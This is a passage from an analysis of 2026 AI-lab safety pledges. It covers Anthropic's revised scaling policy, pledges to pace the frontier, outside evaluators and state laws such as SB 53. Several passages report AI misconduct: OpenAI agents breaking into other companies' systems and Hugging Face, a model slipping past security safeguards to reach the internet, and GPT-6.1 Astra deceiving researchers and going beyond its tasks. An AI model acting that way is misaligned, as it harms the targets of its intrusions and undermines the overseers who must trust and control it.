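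To justify continuing in this second case, the fourth company has to make the others safer. On these invented numbers, its presence would need to cut each rival's risk from 2% to about 1.3% to offset the risk it adds. Amodei believes that Anthropic has this kind of influence. He describes telling new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then "become much more interested". He also concedes that a leading company speeds up the whole field, and that a company's example still has some influence when it is not in the lead. The second point weakens the case against pausing, because a company that fell behind would lose only part of its influence.

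If the marginal risk argument plays a major role in Anthropic's decision to go ahead, the Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both explicitly approve the Risk Report. The trust has no financial stake in Anthropic and elects some of its directors. Normally, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, approve the report and then inform the Board and the trust. If Anthropic relies even partly on the argument when it considers the industry's overall risk high, it must also describe how its safeguards compare with its rivals' and what it has done to alert the public and governments.

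This gives the trust a veto over one kind of reasoning, but the policy does not define a "major" role. The veto also does not apply if Anthropic concludes that its own risks are low and so need not mention its rivals.

### Three promises about competitors

Appendix A of Anthropic's current policy replaces the old promise to pause with three commitments whose triggers depend on competitors. Two of them concern a "highly capable" model, which Anthropic defines as one that crosses its threshold for automating AI research.

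| Scenario | What Anthropic must know | Evidence needed | What it promises | When the duty ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | It has built or will imminently build a highly capable model, and no competitor soon will | "Clear evidence" about competitors | To make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, delaying development and release as needed | When it has made the argument, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
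| Competitors have strong safety measures | Every competitor that has or will soon have such a model can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk | "Strong evidence" | To match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction, delaying as needed | When it judges that it has matched them |
| General upleveling | A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | "Strong evidence" | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay | No stated end |

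Anthropic decides whether each scenario applies. The appendix doesn't specify who makes that decision, but interpreting the policy is one of the Responsible Scaling Officer's duties. The company also admits that it will often lack the information to know whether a scenario applies and will then have to use its best judgment.

The promise for when Anthropic is in the lead is the closest to the old one, because it could require a halt even if nobody else stopped. But the halt would be easier to end than to trigger. Anthropic has to delay only if it has clear evidence that no competitor is close, and it may resume as soon as it stops believing that its lead is significant. Delaying would also shrink its lead while rivals kept working. If Anthropic were six months ahead and considered a lead significant only if it was at least two months, it would have to wait at most four months, whether or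 not it had made its model safe by then.

When competitors are close, Anthropic promises to delay only if it has strong evidence that all of them are careful. The promise does not apply if even one competitor is careless, or if Anthropic cannot see a careful competitor's safeguards well enough to assess them. Neither promise to delay therefore covers the situation critics fear most, in which several companies are close together and at least one is reckless. Anthropic left that gap deliberately because it thinks pausing alone in that situation would do harm.

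Anthropic's upleveling promise does not depend on a highly capable model, so it also applies to today's models. Williams and Freund welcome it as support for a "race to the top". It is the reverse of an escape clause, since a competitor's better conduct raises Anthropic's standard. The promise is also inexpensive, because Anthropic need not adopt a safeguard that would cost it much more than it cost the competitor.

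Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (April 2026) added that the company "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even in cases that the appendix does not cover. This makes clear that Anthropic may still pause alone, but it does not commit the company to doing so.

### Is Anthropic in the lead now?

Anthropic's promise for when it is in the lead has two conditions. By November 2026, the company had come close to meeting the one about its own models.

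A model can cross the AI research threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic also counts the threshold as met if it observes or expects AI progress at twice the normal rate and AI's own contribution plausibly explains much of the increase. Twice the normal rate means two years' progress in one, so in the policy's example, where a model's effective computing power normally grows 9-fold in a year, it would have to grow 81-fold.

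Anthropic made this test harder to meet on 8 July 2026. Version 3.1, from April, required progress to be double the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. Version 3.4 also requires it to be double the fastest sustained rate seen before AI began to help. Suppose progress would have slowed to 0.6 times that record without AI's help, but runs at 1.2 times the record with it. This meets the April test, because 1.2 is twice 0.6, but not the July test, which also requires progress to be twice the record.

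Anthropic explained that it did not want to declare the threshold met if overall progress was constant or slowing, because the threshold is meant to mark when AI starts dramatically improving itself. That aim is reasonable, but the new wording also excludes some cases where progress is speeding up. In the example, progress is 20% faster than ever before and still does not meet the threshold.

The next Risk Report, published in August, covered Anthropic's models as of 15 July, a week after the change took effect. Anthropic wrote in it that the models had not reached the threshold, although it was less confident of this than before. One reason, according to a news item on the trading platform Webull, was that its most concrete tests had become too easy to measure further gains. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic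 risk was low but found it plausible that the July models had already crossed the threshold.

The margin was very small. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) notes that Anthropic had reported an acceleration of less than a factor of 2, and that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version of the report. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards the threshold not having been crossed. In the policy's example of ninefold yearly growth, an acceleration of 1.97 would raise that growth to about 76-fold and an acceleration of 2 would raise it to 81-fold, a difference nobody could measure reliably.

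Then, on 10 November, Anthropic stated in a stock market filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner notes that both statements can be true because one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. But it remains unclear whether Anthropic has, or will "imminently" have, a highly capable model as defined in Appendix A. The filing does not name the future models or give a date, and Anthropic wrote that it was still "evaluating the implications".

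The condition about competitors is much further from being met. Anthropic would need clear evidence that nobody else will soon build such a model, and it cannot inspect its rivals' unreleased systems. Anthropic's own unreleased systems can be well ahead of its released ones. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* describes an unreleased system, which the company calls Model 2, that scored 62.8% on a test of substituting for its researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5.

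On the public evidence, Anthropic's promise to delay while in the lead does not apply. Its promise to match careful competitors probably does not apply either, because that requires strong evidence that OpenAI and every other close competitor can show they have contained catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents had broken into other companies' systems only four months before the filing. So Anthropic has met its most serious threshold, but as far as outsiders can tell, Appendix A does not require it to delay.

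Anthropic has adopted a small delay, a 14-day wait before using new models in AI research. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that Amodei said the wait could grow over time. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the offer so inadequate that it left him almost speechless. He assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of models would follow once AI began improving itself. Six 14-day waits would add twelve weeks, or less if the company could do other useful work in the meantime.

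### Was Anthropic right to withdraw the promise?

Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first, mainly because dropping the pause promise made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking the old promise would have attracted scrutiny from the public and perhaps from regulators. A pause would also have been a credible sign that Anthropic thought the danger was serious, unlike a report that admits high risk while defending a release.

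Their view became more favourable after they studied the details. They thought the Risk Reports and the roadmap added significant value, and they had never considered it likely that Anthropic would pause. They compared three choices. Anthropic could keep its promise to pause and fall behind, keep the promise and use its escape clause later, or drop the promise openly and explain why. They preferred the open approach, because using the clause would have given the company a reason to argue that its added risk was small even when it was not.

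The complaint by Stop the AI Race that Anthropic dropped the promise "quietly" is unfair. Anthropic (2026) announced the new version on its website and discussed its reasons, and Karnofsky acknowledged that the biggest change was the move away from implied promises to pause unilaterally. People who had relied on the old promise could see that it was gone and judge the company accordingly.

Anthropic was honest about the change, but that does not show the change was necessary. Anthropic wrote in version 3.0 that the situation it feared, in which it paused while less careful rivals moved ahead, "has not yet arisen". The escape clause already covered that situation. Anthropic could have kept the promise, moved the clause from the footnote to the first page, and required the Board and the trust to approve any use of it. Williams and Freund do not consider this option, although they suggest Anthropic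 could have made more unconditional promises, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or Board approval before releasing models above a certain capability.

Anthropic's best answer is that the old rules discouraged candour, because declaring a threshold met could have forced the company to stop. In November, Anthropic declared its AI research threshold met on the basis of forecasts, before any released model had clearly reached it. This partly supports the argument, since Anthropic might have been slower to make the declaration if a pause had followed. Critics can use the same event to argue that Anthropic found the declaration easy because it required so little of the company. Both sides are probably right, so a company may have to choose between a threshold it reports early and one that forces it to stop, unless someone else decides when the threshold has been met.

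Ghosts in the Machine's *Anthropic* (2026), a news briefing, repeats TechCrunch's caution that a share prospectus like this filing is both disclosure and marketing. The public also cannot check the forecasts behind the declaration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. However, Anthropic gave METR access earlier than its policy required, since the policy's minimum standard calls for an outside review only once a Risk Report covers highly capable models.

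Williams and Freund also objected that a company which blames its retreat on a lack of collective action should campaign harder for regulation. That criticism was fair in March, but it has been weaker since November, when Amodei published an outline for legislation that includes limits on how fast AI can improve itself.

### Promises that their maker can amend

A company that can amend a pledge has three options when the pledge falls due: keep it, break it or amend it. If the company considers only its own costs, it chooses the cheapest option. Suppose that keeping the pledge would cost $1 billion, breaking it would do $2 billion of damage to the company's reputation, and amending it beforehand would do $300 million of damage. The company would amend the pledge, so the most the pledge can make it lose is $300 million, however much damage breaking it would do.

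Anthropic's record fits this pattern. It kept the ASL-3 promise, which required expensive preparation but no halt, and withdrew the promise that might have required a halt. Its record is also consistent with a sincere change of mind about whether pausing alone would help. The timing of the amendments is suspicious but doesn't settle which explanation is right. Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before applying it, removed the entry-level researcher threshold thirteen days after reporting that it was near, and raised the remaining threshold a week before the date on which METR thought Anthropic's models might have crossed it.

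Not every amendment loosened the policy. In April 2026, version 3.2 gave the trust power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. In May, version 3.3 tightened the threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons in one respect and loosened it in another. The threshold now covers attacks about as bad as COVID-19, while the earlier text covered only far worse ones. But a model now has to replace scarce expertise that only a few hundred specialists have, whereas before it only had to give a capable team significant help. A rule against all amendments would have blocked changes like these as well as the convenient ones.

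A notice period would deal with the timing problem with fewer drawbacks. At present, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the Board approves them after consulting the trust, which has no veto. Anthropic must publish a new version by the day it takes effect but need not give advance notice. If Anthropic had been required to wait six months before loosening the policy, the old security standard would have applied when it released Claude Opus 4, and the April version of the research threshold would still have been in force in November. Changes that tightened the policy could take effect immediately, and the trust could decide how to classify changes that did both.

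Ghosts in the Machine reports that Anthropic also warned investors in early November that it might rewrite the policy. On 2 December, Anthropic still listed version 3.4 as current. The company has declared the research threshold met, so the duties tied to it are already in force. If it now loosens its plans for that threshold, that will be stronger evidence against the policy than any earlier change.

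Anthropic's withdrawal of its promise cannot show how other companies would behave. Its safety-minded founders and a trust with some power over its Board might make it more likely than others to keep a promise, but it also thinks that its presence at the frontier makes AI safer, which gives it a reason to avoid pausing that a less idealistic company might not have. Williams and Freund counted eleven other companies with similar frameworks and worried that some would use version 3.0 as an excuse to weaken theirs. Six months later, OpenAI still had its rule about halting at the Critical level, and it restricted work on Astra because of it. That restriction delayed OpenAI by weeks but did not lose it its place in the race, and Anthropic withdrew its promise before it had to choose between the promise and its own place. Separating the effect of a company's character from the effect of its power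 to amend its promises would require comparing companies that faced the same trigger and had as much to lose by stopping, where only some could rewrite their promises.

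## Does a pledge change anything before its condition is met?

A company can withdraw a conditional promise before its condition is met, as Anthropic did. Defenders argue that such promises can still do some good before then by changing what rivals, employees and governments expect. The events of 2026 provide a rough test of this argument. From January onwards, the heads of the leading AI companies said they would welcome a slower pace, but by December only some of their companies' actions had been consistent with those statements.

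### From Davos to the September essay

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January, Hassabis said that "maybe it would be good to have a slightly slower pace", as quoted in Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help*. Amodei said he would also prefer a slower pace and that the world would be better off. But he did not think his company could act on this preference because "we have geopolitical adversaries building the same technology at a similar pace", as quoted in The AI Daily Brief.

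In a separate appearance, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause, to give regulation and society time to catch up, if all the other big AI companies were willing to pause. "I think so," he replied, in an exchange reproduced in New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026). The campaign Stop the AI Race has used remarks like this to ask for a formal promise, but Hassabis said only that he thought he would advocate a pause, not that Google DeepMind would join it.

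In June, the two leading AI companies set out different views on the pace of AI. OpenAI argued in a report on 3 June that decisions about that pace "should not be left to any one lab, company, or special interest group", and that democratic governments must set the rules, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published on 4 June, called for the world to have the option of a pause, provided that "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries" agreed to stop on the same terms, as Fortune reported. Anthropic also wanted rules on what would start and end the pause and who would oversee it. It conceded that one company could pause more easily alone, but said this would mostly hand the lead to whoever kept going, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*.

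Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offered to stop alone, and they differed over who should arrange a joint stop. OpenAI published its report first, so it was not replying to Anthropic. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, doubted that Anthropic was sincere. "I think he wants to keep going full speed ahead," he said of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*.

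On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed its agents' break-ins, employees of the leading companies released their letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", because companies believed they were close to automating AI research. They did not ask any company to slow down. The letter now has 1,386 signatories, many of them senior, including Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, added a comment that he would like labs to start designing such mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved.

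Amodei (2026) went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which borrowed the letter's phrase and said that companies must improve their models more slowly. Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed the essay the same day. Amodei specified that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

He wrote that two things had convinced him. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, which made him fear that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet. By his own account, these events changed his mind, rather than any promise from a rival, although the letter gave his policy a name and may have shown him how much support it would have inside other companies.

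### Three steps, one promise

Amodei's plan begins with embedded evaluators at every frontier company. They would check that the company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. Anthropic committed to this immediately and asked governments to require it of other companies. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. They would need government support, because some forms of coordination between competitors are legally difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

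Anthropic promised only to bring in independent evaluators, which does not slow a company down. The parts of the plan that would slow it down all depend on others. The essay therefore commits Anthropic to much less than its title suggests, but the evaluators could still help bring about the rest of the plan. In the two-lab game, a lab pauses only if it is fairly sure that its rival will too, and a rival that already has independent evaluators inside is easier to believe. Amodei called bringing in evaluators the key to verifying any later commitment.

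He also said that in the second step, democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead China. Suppose American companies are six months ahead and both sides would otherwise advance at the same speed. If the Americans drop to half speed, China catches up in 12 months. The Americans make six months' progress in that time instead of 12, so they gain six months. If they drop to three-quarters speed, China catches up in 24 months, and the Americans make 18 months' progress instead of 24, which again gains them six months. However much they slow down, the time they gain before China catches up equals their lead.

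Amodei thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. On these assumptions, companies in democracies could not gain that much time by themselves unless they were already a year or two ahead. This helps explain why he combined pacing with controls on chip exports. If the controls slowed China to three-quarters of its speed while the Americans ran at half of theirs, China would take 24 months to catch up and the Americans would gain 12 months instead of six.

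### The evaluators at Anthropic

Anthropic acted on its one firm promise within five weeks. On 15 October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give a team from METR employee-like access. Six METR employees received equipment and workspace in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic was also working with the evaluators SecureBio and Accenture, and was in early talks with Hugging Face.

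But METR's work inside Anthropic had started before the promise. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working there from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and took no payment, although Anthropic gave them free use of its models. METR had also reviewed several of the company's Risk Reports over the previous year.

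Amodei's public promise on 12 September cannot have started work that began on 12 August. It may have led Anthropic to widen METR's access, or Amodei may have been announcing something the company had already decided privately. There was also political pressure, and Anthropic cites both the September promise and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in its October announcement. Companies that signed the Accord pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. To separate these influences, an outsider would need to know what access METR had in August, what Anthropic added after 12 September, and what it added only after signing the Accord. If nearly all of the access dated from August, the promise mostly publicised an existing arrangement.

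Publicity can still have an effect, because it makes the arrangement harder to end quietly. Anthropic is most likely to want to end it after the evaluators publish something unwelcome. METR published its disagreement with Anthropic over the AI research threshold on 5 November, five days before Anthropic declared the threshold met. The evaluators may have influenced that declaration, but Anthropic was also about to sell shares, which gave it its own reasons to be candid with investors.

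Four days after Amodei's essay, SE Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR was not a meaningful check because it lacked the independence, staff and authority for the job. METR had acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thought that the rules for accountants would probably force METR to step aside.

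METR's public disagreement with Anthropic is some evidence against the fear that METR's staff would be too friendly with the company to criticise it. The objection that METR lacks authority is harder to answer. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence, and whether METR's findings depended on that evidence, but it could not publish the evidence itself. It also cannot stop a training run, and Gyges pointed out that Anthropic can take away whatever authority METR has. The evaluators make it harder for Anthropic to hide a danger, but the company still decides what to do about it.

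### OpenAI's share sale and its shelved model

Amodei's essay probably did not cause OpenAI to postpone its share sale. OpenAI announced the postponement the same weekend, and companies rarely change plans of that size in a day or two. OpenAI's own break-in in July is a better explanation, and it could also explain why Altman supported Amodei. Investors would have asked about the break-in too, so OpenAI had an ordinary financial reason to wait. Board papers from August could show which reason mattered most. In any case, postponing a share sale does not by itself slow a company's model development.

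OpenAI's next decision did affect a model. On 28 September the company confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI had planned to launch it in October, and people expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). In internal tests the model did not follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers, and went beyond its assigned tasks.

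Giving up the launch of a leading model is a sacrifice, but nothing Altman endorsed on 12 September required it. Amodei had called for common safety standards but had not supplied any. OpenAI already had an internal standard and a framework that called for safeguards against misalignment. The company also had a commercial motive, because few customers want an agent that acts without their permission, and after July another incident would have been far more damaging. The September statements may have made the decision easier to announce, but each of these other explanations is stronger.

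If OpenAI had earlier released a model that did about as badly on the same tests, it must have since tightened its standard for release, and dated records could show whether it did so after the break-in or after 12 September. If no earlier model had done so badly, the existing rule is enough to explain the decision.

Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra also interrupted OpenAI's releases only briefly. The company had launched GPT-6 Astra at the start of September and two more GPT-6 models, Sol and Luna, the week before the cancellation. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. Customers therefore waited perhaps two to six weeks longer than OpenAI had intended for a better Astra.

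### What Anthropic gave up in November

In his essay of 30 November, Amodei described the most substantial steps of the year. Anthropic had postponed the start of its next model's pre-training, the long first stage of training, from November to January. According to The Straits Times, the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its safety and security progress by then. It had delayed full internal use of one frontier model. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

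Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. Amodei said the delay had helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

These steps are better evidence than the September endorsements, because a company that takes researchers off its next model loses their work even if no rival does the same. They also count against Giansiracusa's view that Amodei wanted to go at full speed. But Anthropic did less on the step that would have set it back most. Amodei proposed that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to develop the next one. Acting alone, Anthropic will wait 14 days, roughly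 a sixth to a quarter as long.

Defenders of conditional pledges would expect this gap, since a company that fears being overtaken will do less alone than it would alongside its rivals. A company that wanted credit for little effort might do the same. If OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted a 60-day wait, the company that feared being overtaken would lengthen its own wait, while the one that wanted easy credit would look for a reason not to.

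Amodei presented the steps as showing that Anthropic believed in the principles he wanted lawmakers to adopt. He also stressed that no security incident had prompted the training delay. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, contrasts this with OpenAI, which delayed training its most powerful models in September after an internal model got around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission.

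Anthropic was nevertheless under pressure. Calls for new restrictions on AI were growing in Washington, where Lotz expected the balance of power to shift soon. The company had just declared its own research threshold met, which triggered further duties under its safety policy. Several prominent safety researchers had broken with it in recent months, and in mid-November a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. A few days later, on the day Anthropic went public, more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters.

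Knowing when Anthropic decided to delay pre-training would help to identify the reason. If it decided in October, neither the declaration about the threshold nor the November protest can have caused the delay, and the September plan becomes a more plausible reason. If it decided in the last week of November, its critics probably deserve more of the credit. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) takes a similarly mixed view of Anthropic's record, saying that the company sometimes does the right thing to its near-term disadvantage and sometimes doesn't, and that at other times circumstances force its decisions in ways that are not obvious.

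Investors did not seem to mind the delay. Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened after the announcement. The delay may not explain the rise, because the shares had fallen below their offer price the week before and rumours about the company had circulated over the weekend. If it does, the delay was less of a sacrifice than it looked, and the excuse that shareholders will not let a company slow down is weaker.

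### New models and faster progress

Evidence on the other side is easy to find. In November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and went public in a record share offering, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. On 20 November METR reported that AI time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. A time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

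Neither release broke a promise. Amodei had ruled out a halt in September, and both companies had probably done much of the work on these models before he wrote. The timing of Anthropic's pause on general releases is more awkward, because the pause appears to have started after Fable 5.2 came out, and a company gives up least by pausing when its best product is new.

Anthropic had not promised to stay private either, but its share offering may make future restraint harder, because it now answers to outside shareholders who gain from rapid growth. OpenAI was more cautious on this measure, although Anthropic had made the more specific promise. That does not fit well with the idea that pledges drove the companies' behavior.

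METR's doubling time gives a rough idea of how much the voluntary delays are worth. If a delay of *d* months held back all of a company's progress, its models' time horizon would miss out on growth by a factor of

2^(*d*/3.6).

| Delay | Growth forgone at most |
|---|---|
| 14 days, Anthropic's wait | 9% |
| Six weeks, Anthropic's minimum training delay | 30% |
| 60 days, Amodei's lower recommendation | 46% |
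| 90 days, Amodei's upper recommendation | 77% |

These figures are upper limits, because a company can keep improving its models in other ways while it waits. Even so, at the current pace of progress, a six-week delay is noticeable and a 14-day delay is slight.

Nobody can yet say whether the September statements slowed anything. METR estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic's scores on an index of model capabilities had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Nearly all of that period came before Amodei's essay, so the estimate is mainly useful as a baseline for judging later progress. It is also very uncertain. If Anthropic slowed by a fifth, the multiple would fall from 1.9 to about 1.5, which is still inside the interval. Outsiders would need a much larger slowdown, or much more data, to be confident that the pace had changed.

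### Separating the pledge from everything else

The July break-in and the politics that followed affected all the leading American companies, so a change at one company after September proves little. It would be better to compare companies that promised to slow down with companies that did not, over the same months:

*effect of the pledge = change at companies that pledged − change at companies that did not*

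Suppose the average time between major model releases grew from 10 weeks to 16 at the companies that pledged, and from 10 weeks to 14 at the others. Events that affected everyone would account for four of the six extra weeks. The pledge, or something else that set those companies apart, would account for the other two.

Comparing AI companies that pledged with those that did not works poorly because there are too few companies. The leaders of four of them endorsed pacing on the same day, which leaves Meta as the obvious American comparison, and Meta could differ from the other four for many reasons. If pledges encourage rivals to slow down, as their defenders argue, companies that never pledged will slow down too, and the comparison will understate the effect. Researchers would then have to look for a rival that changed its plans after a particular pledge and gave that pledge as its reason.

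OpenAI's embedded assessments are the closest example of this. Amodei called for evaluators at every frontier company in September, and in November OpenAI announced that four organisations would begin assessing its models and safeguards. But between those dates the White House had asked the industry for something similar, and OpenAI's own break-in had also given it a reason to bring in outsiders. It would be much stronger evidence if a rival copied a part of Amodei's plan that the Accord did not cover, such as the 14-day wait.

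Anthropic delivered the evaluators it had promised, but adopted a much weaker version of the waiting period it had only recommended. That suggests a firm promise matters. But evaluators cost far less than a long wait, which could explain the same pattern. The staff transfers suggest a firm promise matters less, because they were expensive and Amodei had announced only "a broader push" on safety in September. The best-supported effect of the September pledge is therefore narrow. It made Anthropic's arrangement with its evaluators public, and probably made it wider and more durable than it would otherwise have been.

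### What would have to come before a pause

According to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026), Amodei wrote on X on 6 December that the American AI industry should pause only as part of a global move that included China. Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, describes the condition as a verifiable global freeze. Amodei called the chances of China joining "very low" but added that "we should try".

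Amodei thought a slowdown was more realistic, with democracies constraining China through security and export measures, and China limiting its own development because AI threatens the Communist Party. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026) reports that he also questioned whether an agreement to halt could last. The alternatives he mentioned included national regulations and limits on distillation (training one model on the outputs of another).

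A week earlier, Amodei had rejected a pause, partly because he feared that authoritarian states would get ahead. A freeze that included China would largely remove that objection. He still thinks a pause is very unlikely, but he is now more willing to say that a global one would be worth having. This is an opinion about what the industry should do, and he did not promise that Anthropic would stop if China did.

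The other leaders have been less specific:

| Leader | Most relevant statements in 2026 | Condition for a pause |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, Anthropic | Would support a global pause (December) | A verifiable freeze that includes China |
| Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Would advocate a pause that everyone joined (January); endorsed pacing (September) | Every other major company takes part |
| Altman, OpenAI | Endorsed pacing and discussed a joint pause with staff (September); proposed evolving limits on AI (November) | No general condition, though OpenAI's framework has its own rule for Critical models |
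| Musk, SpaceX | Endorsed pacing (September) | None in that endorsement |

The conditions have barely changed since January, when Hassabis answered a question about a pause that every company joined and Amodei pointed to foreign rivals. Growing alarm has led the companies to delay some of their own work, but it has not made a worldwide pause much easier to arrange. In his November essay, Amodei welcomed White House steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Those steps are a small move towards a worldwide pause, but even with a hotline the two governments would be a long way from checking each other's data centres.

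## Can law or government hold a company to its pledge?

A company's safety pledge is usually not a contract, because the public gives nothing in return for it. Nobody can sue Anthropic simply for dropping its promise to pause, or OpenAI for never offering to help a rival. To hold a company to its pledge, an outsider needs a law that turns the promise into a duty or treats a false promise as deception. Several such laws exist, with very different penalties.

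| Law | Status in December 2026 | Who enforces it | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | State attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | State attorney general and a new office in the financial regulator | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | European Commission | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
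| California's Unfair Competition Law | In force | State attorney general, and private plaintiffs in some cases | Up to $2,500 per violation in state cases, plus court orders |
| US securities law | In force | Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and investors | Fines and damages with no single cap |

### The text that California can enforce

SB 53 comes closest to making a company keep its pledge. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, part of SB 53, requires a large developer to publish a safety framework for its frontier models and comply with it. The framework must cover ten subjects, including danger thresholds, outside assessments and the risks of using a model internally. But the company sets the thresholds, so a framework that never requires a pause can satisfy the law.

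If the framework does require a halt, a company that carries on is breaking the law. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* caps the penalty at $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue. If halting would lose a company $20 billion, the attorney general would have to prove at least 20,000 violations for the penalties to match that loss. The bill originally allowed $10 million per violation. A California Assembly analysis lists the lower cap among the late amendments, along with an exemption for misleading statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith.

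A company can also change its framework at any time, though it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days if the change is material. SB 53 therefore discourages companies slightly from breaking a pledge and hardly at all from amending one, but it does ensure that outsiders learn of material changes.

The promise that journalists and protesters quote may differ from the one the attorney general can enforce. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy leaves the company's SB 53 duties to separate documents, and OpenAI covers its own in the *Frontier Governance Framework*. In the February 2026 dispute over safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex, a watchdog accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, which OpenAI denied, according to Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim* (2026). The watchdog treated OpenAI's Preparedness Framework as the enforceable text. OpenAI published the *Frontier Governance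 Framework* three months later, so anyone making the same accusation now would have to find a promise of the missing safeguard in that document or persuade a court that the older framework still counts.

SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a developer manages it, wherever the developer makes them. If Anthropic wrote in a blog post that it had tested a model when it hadn't, the attorney general could take action over the post. But a company that meant its promise and later changed its mind has not lied, so the ban is more useful against false reports than against abandoned plans.

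California's SB 53 did not require OpenAI to tell the state about the most serious incident of the law's first year, the July attack on Hugging Face, as KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains. Companies must report only incidents that injure or kill someone or cause catastrophic harm, and the law excludes safety evaluations of the kind OpenAI was running. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later laws, and lists better incident reporting among the things California still needs. By that standard the gap is serious, because the state missed the kind of evidence the law was meant to gather.

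New York's law will be similar. The governor signed the final version in March (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). It applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, the same threshold as in California (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). The financial regulator will share enforcement with the attorney general, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law (American Enterprise Institute, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026).

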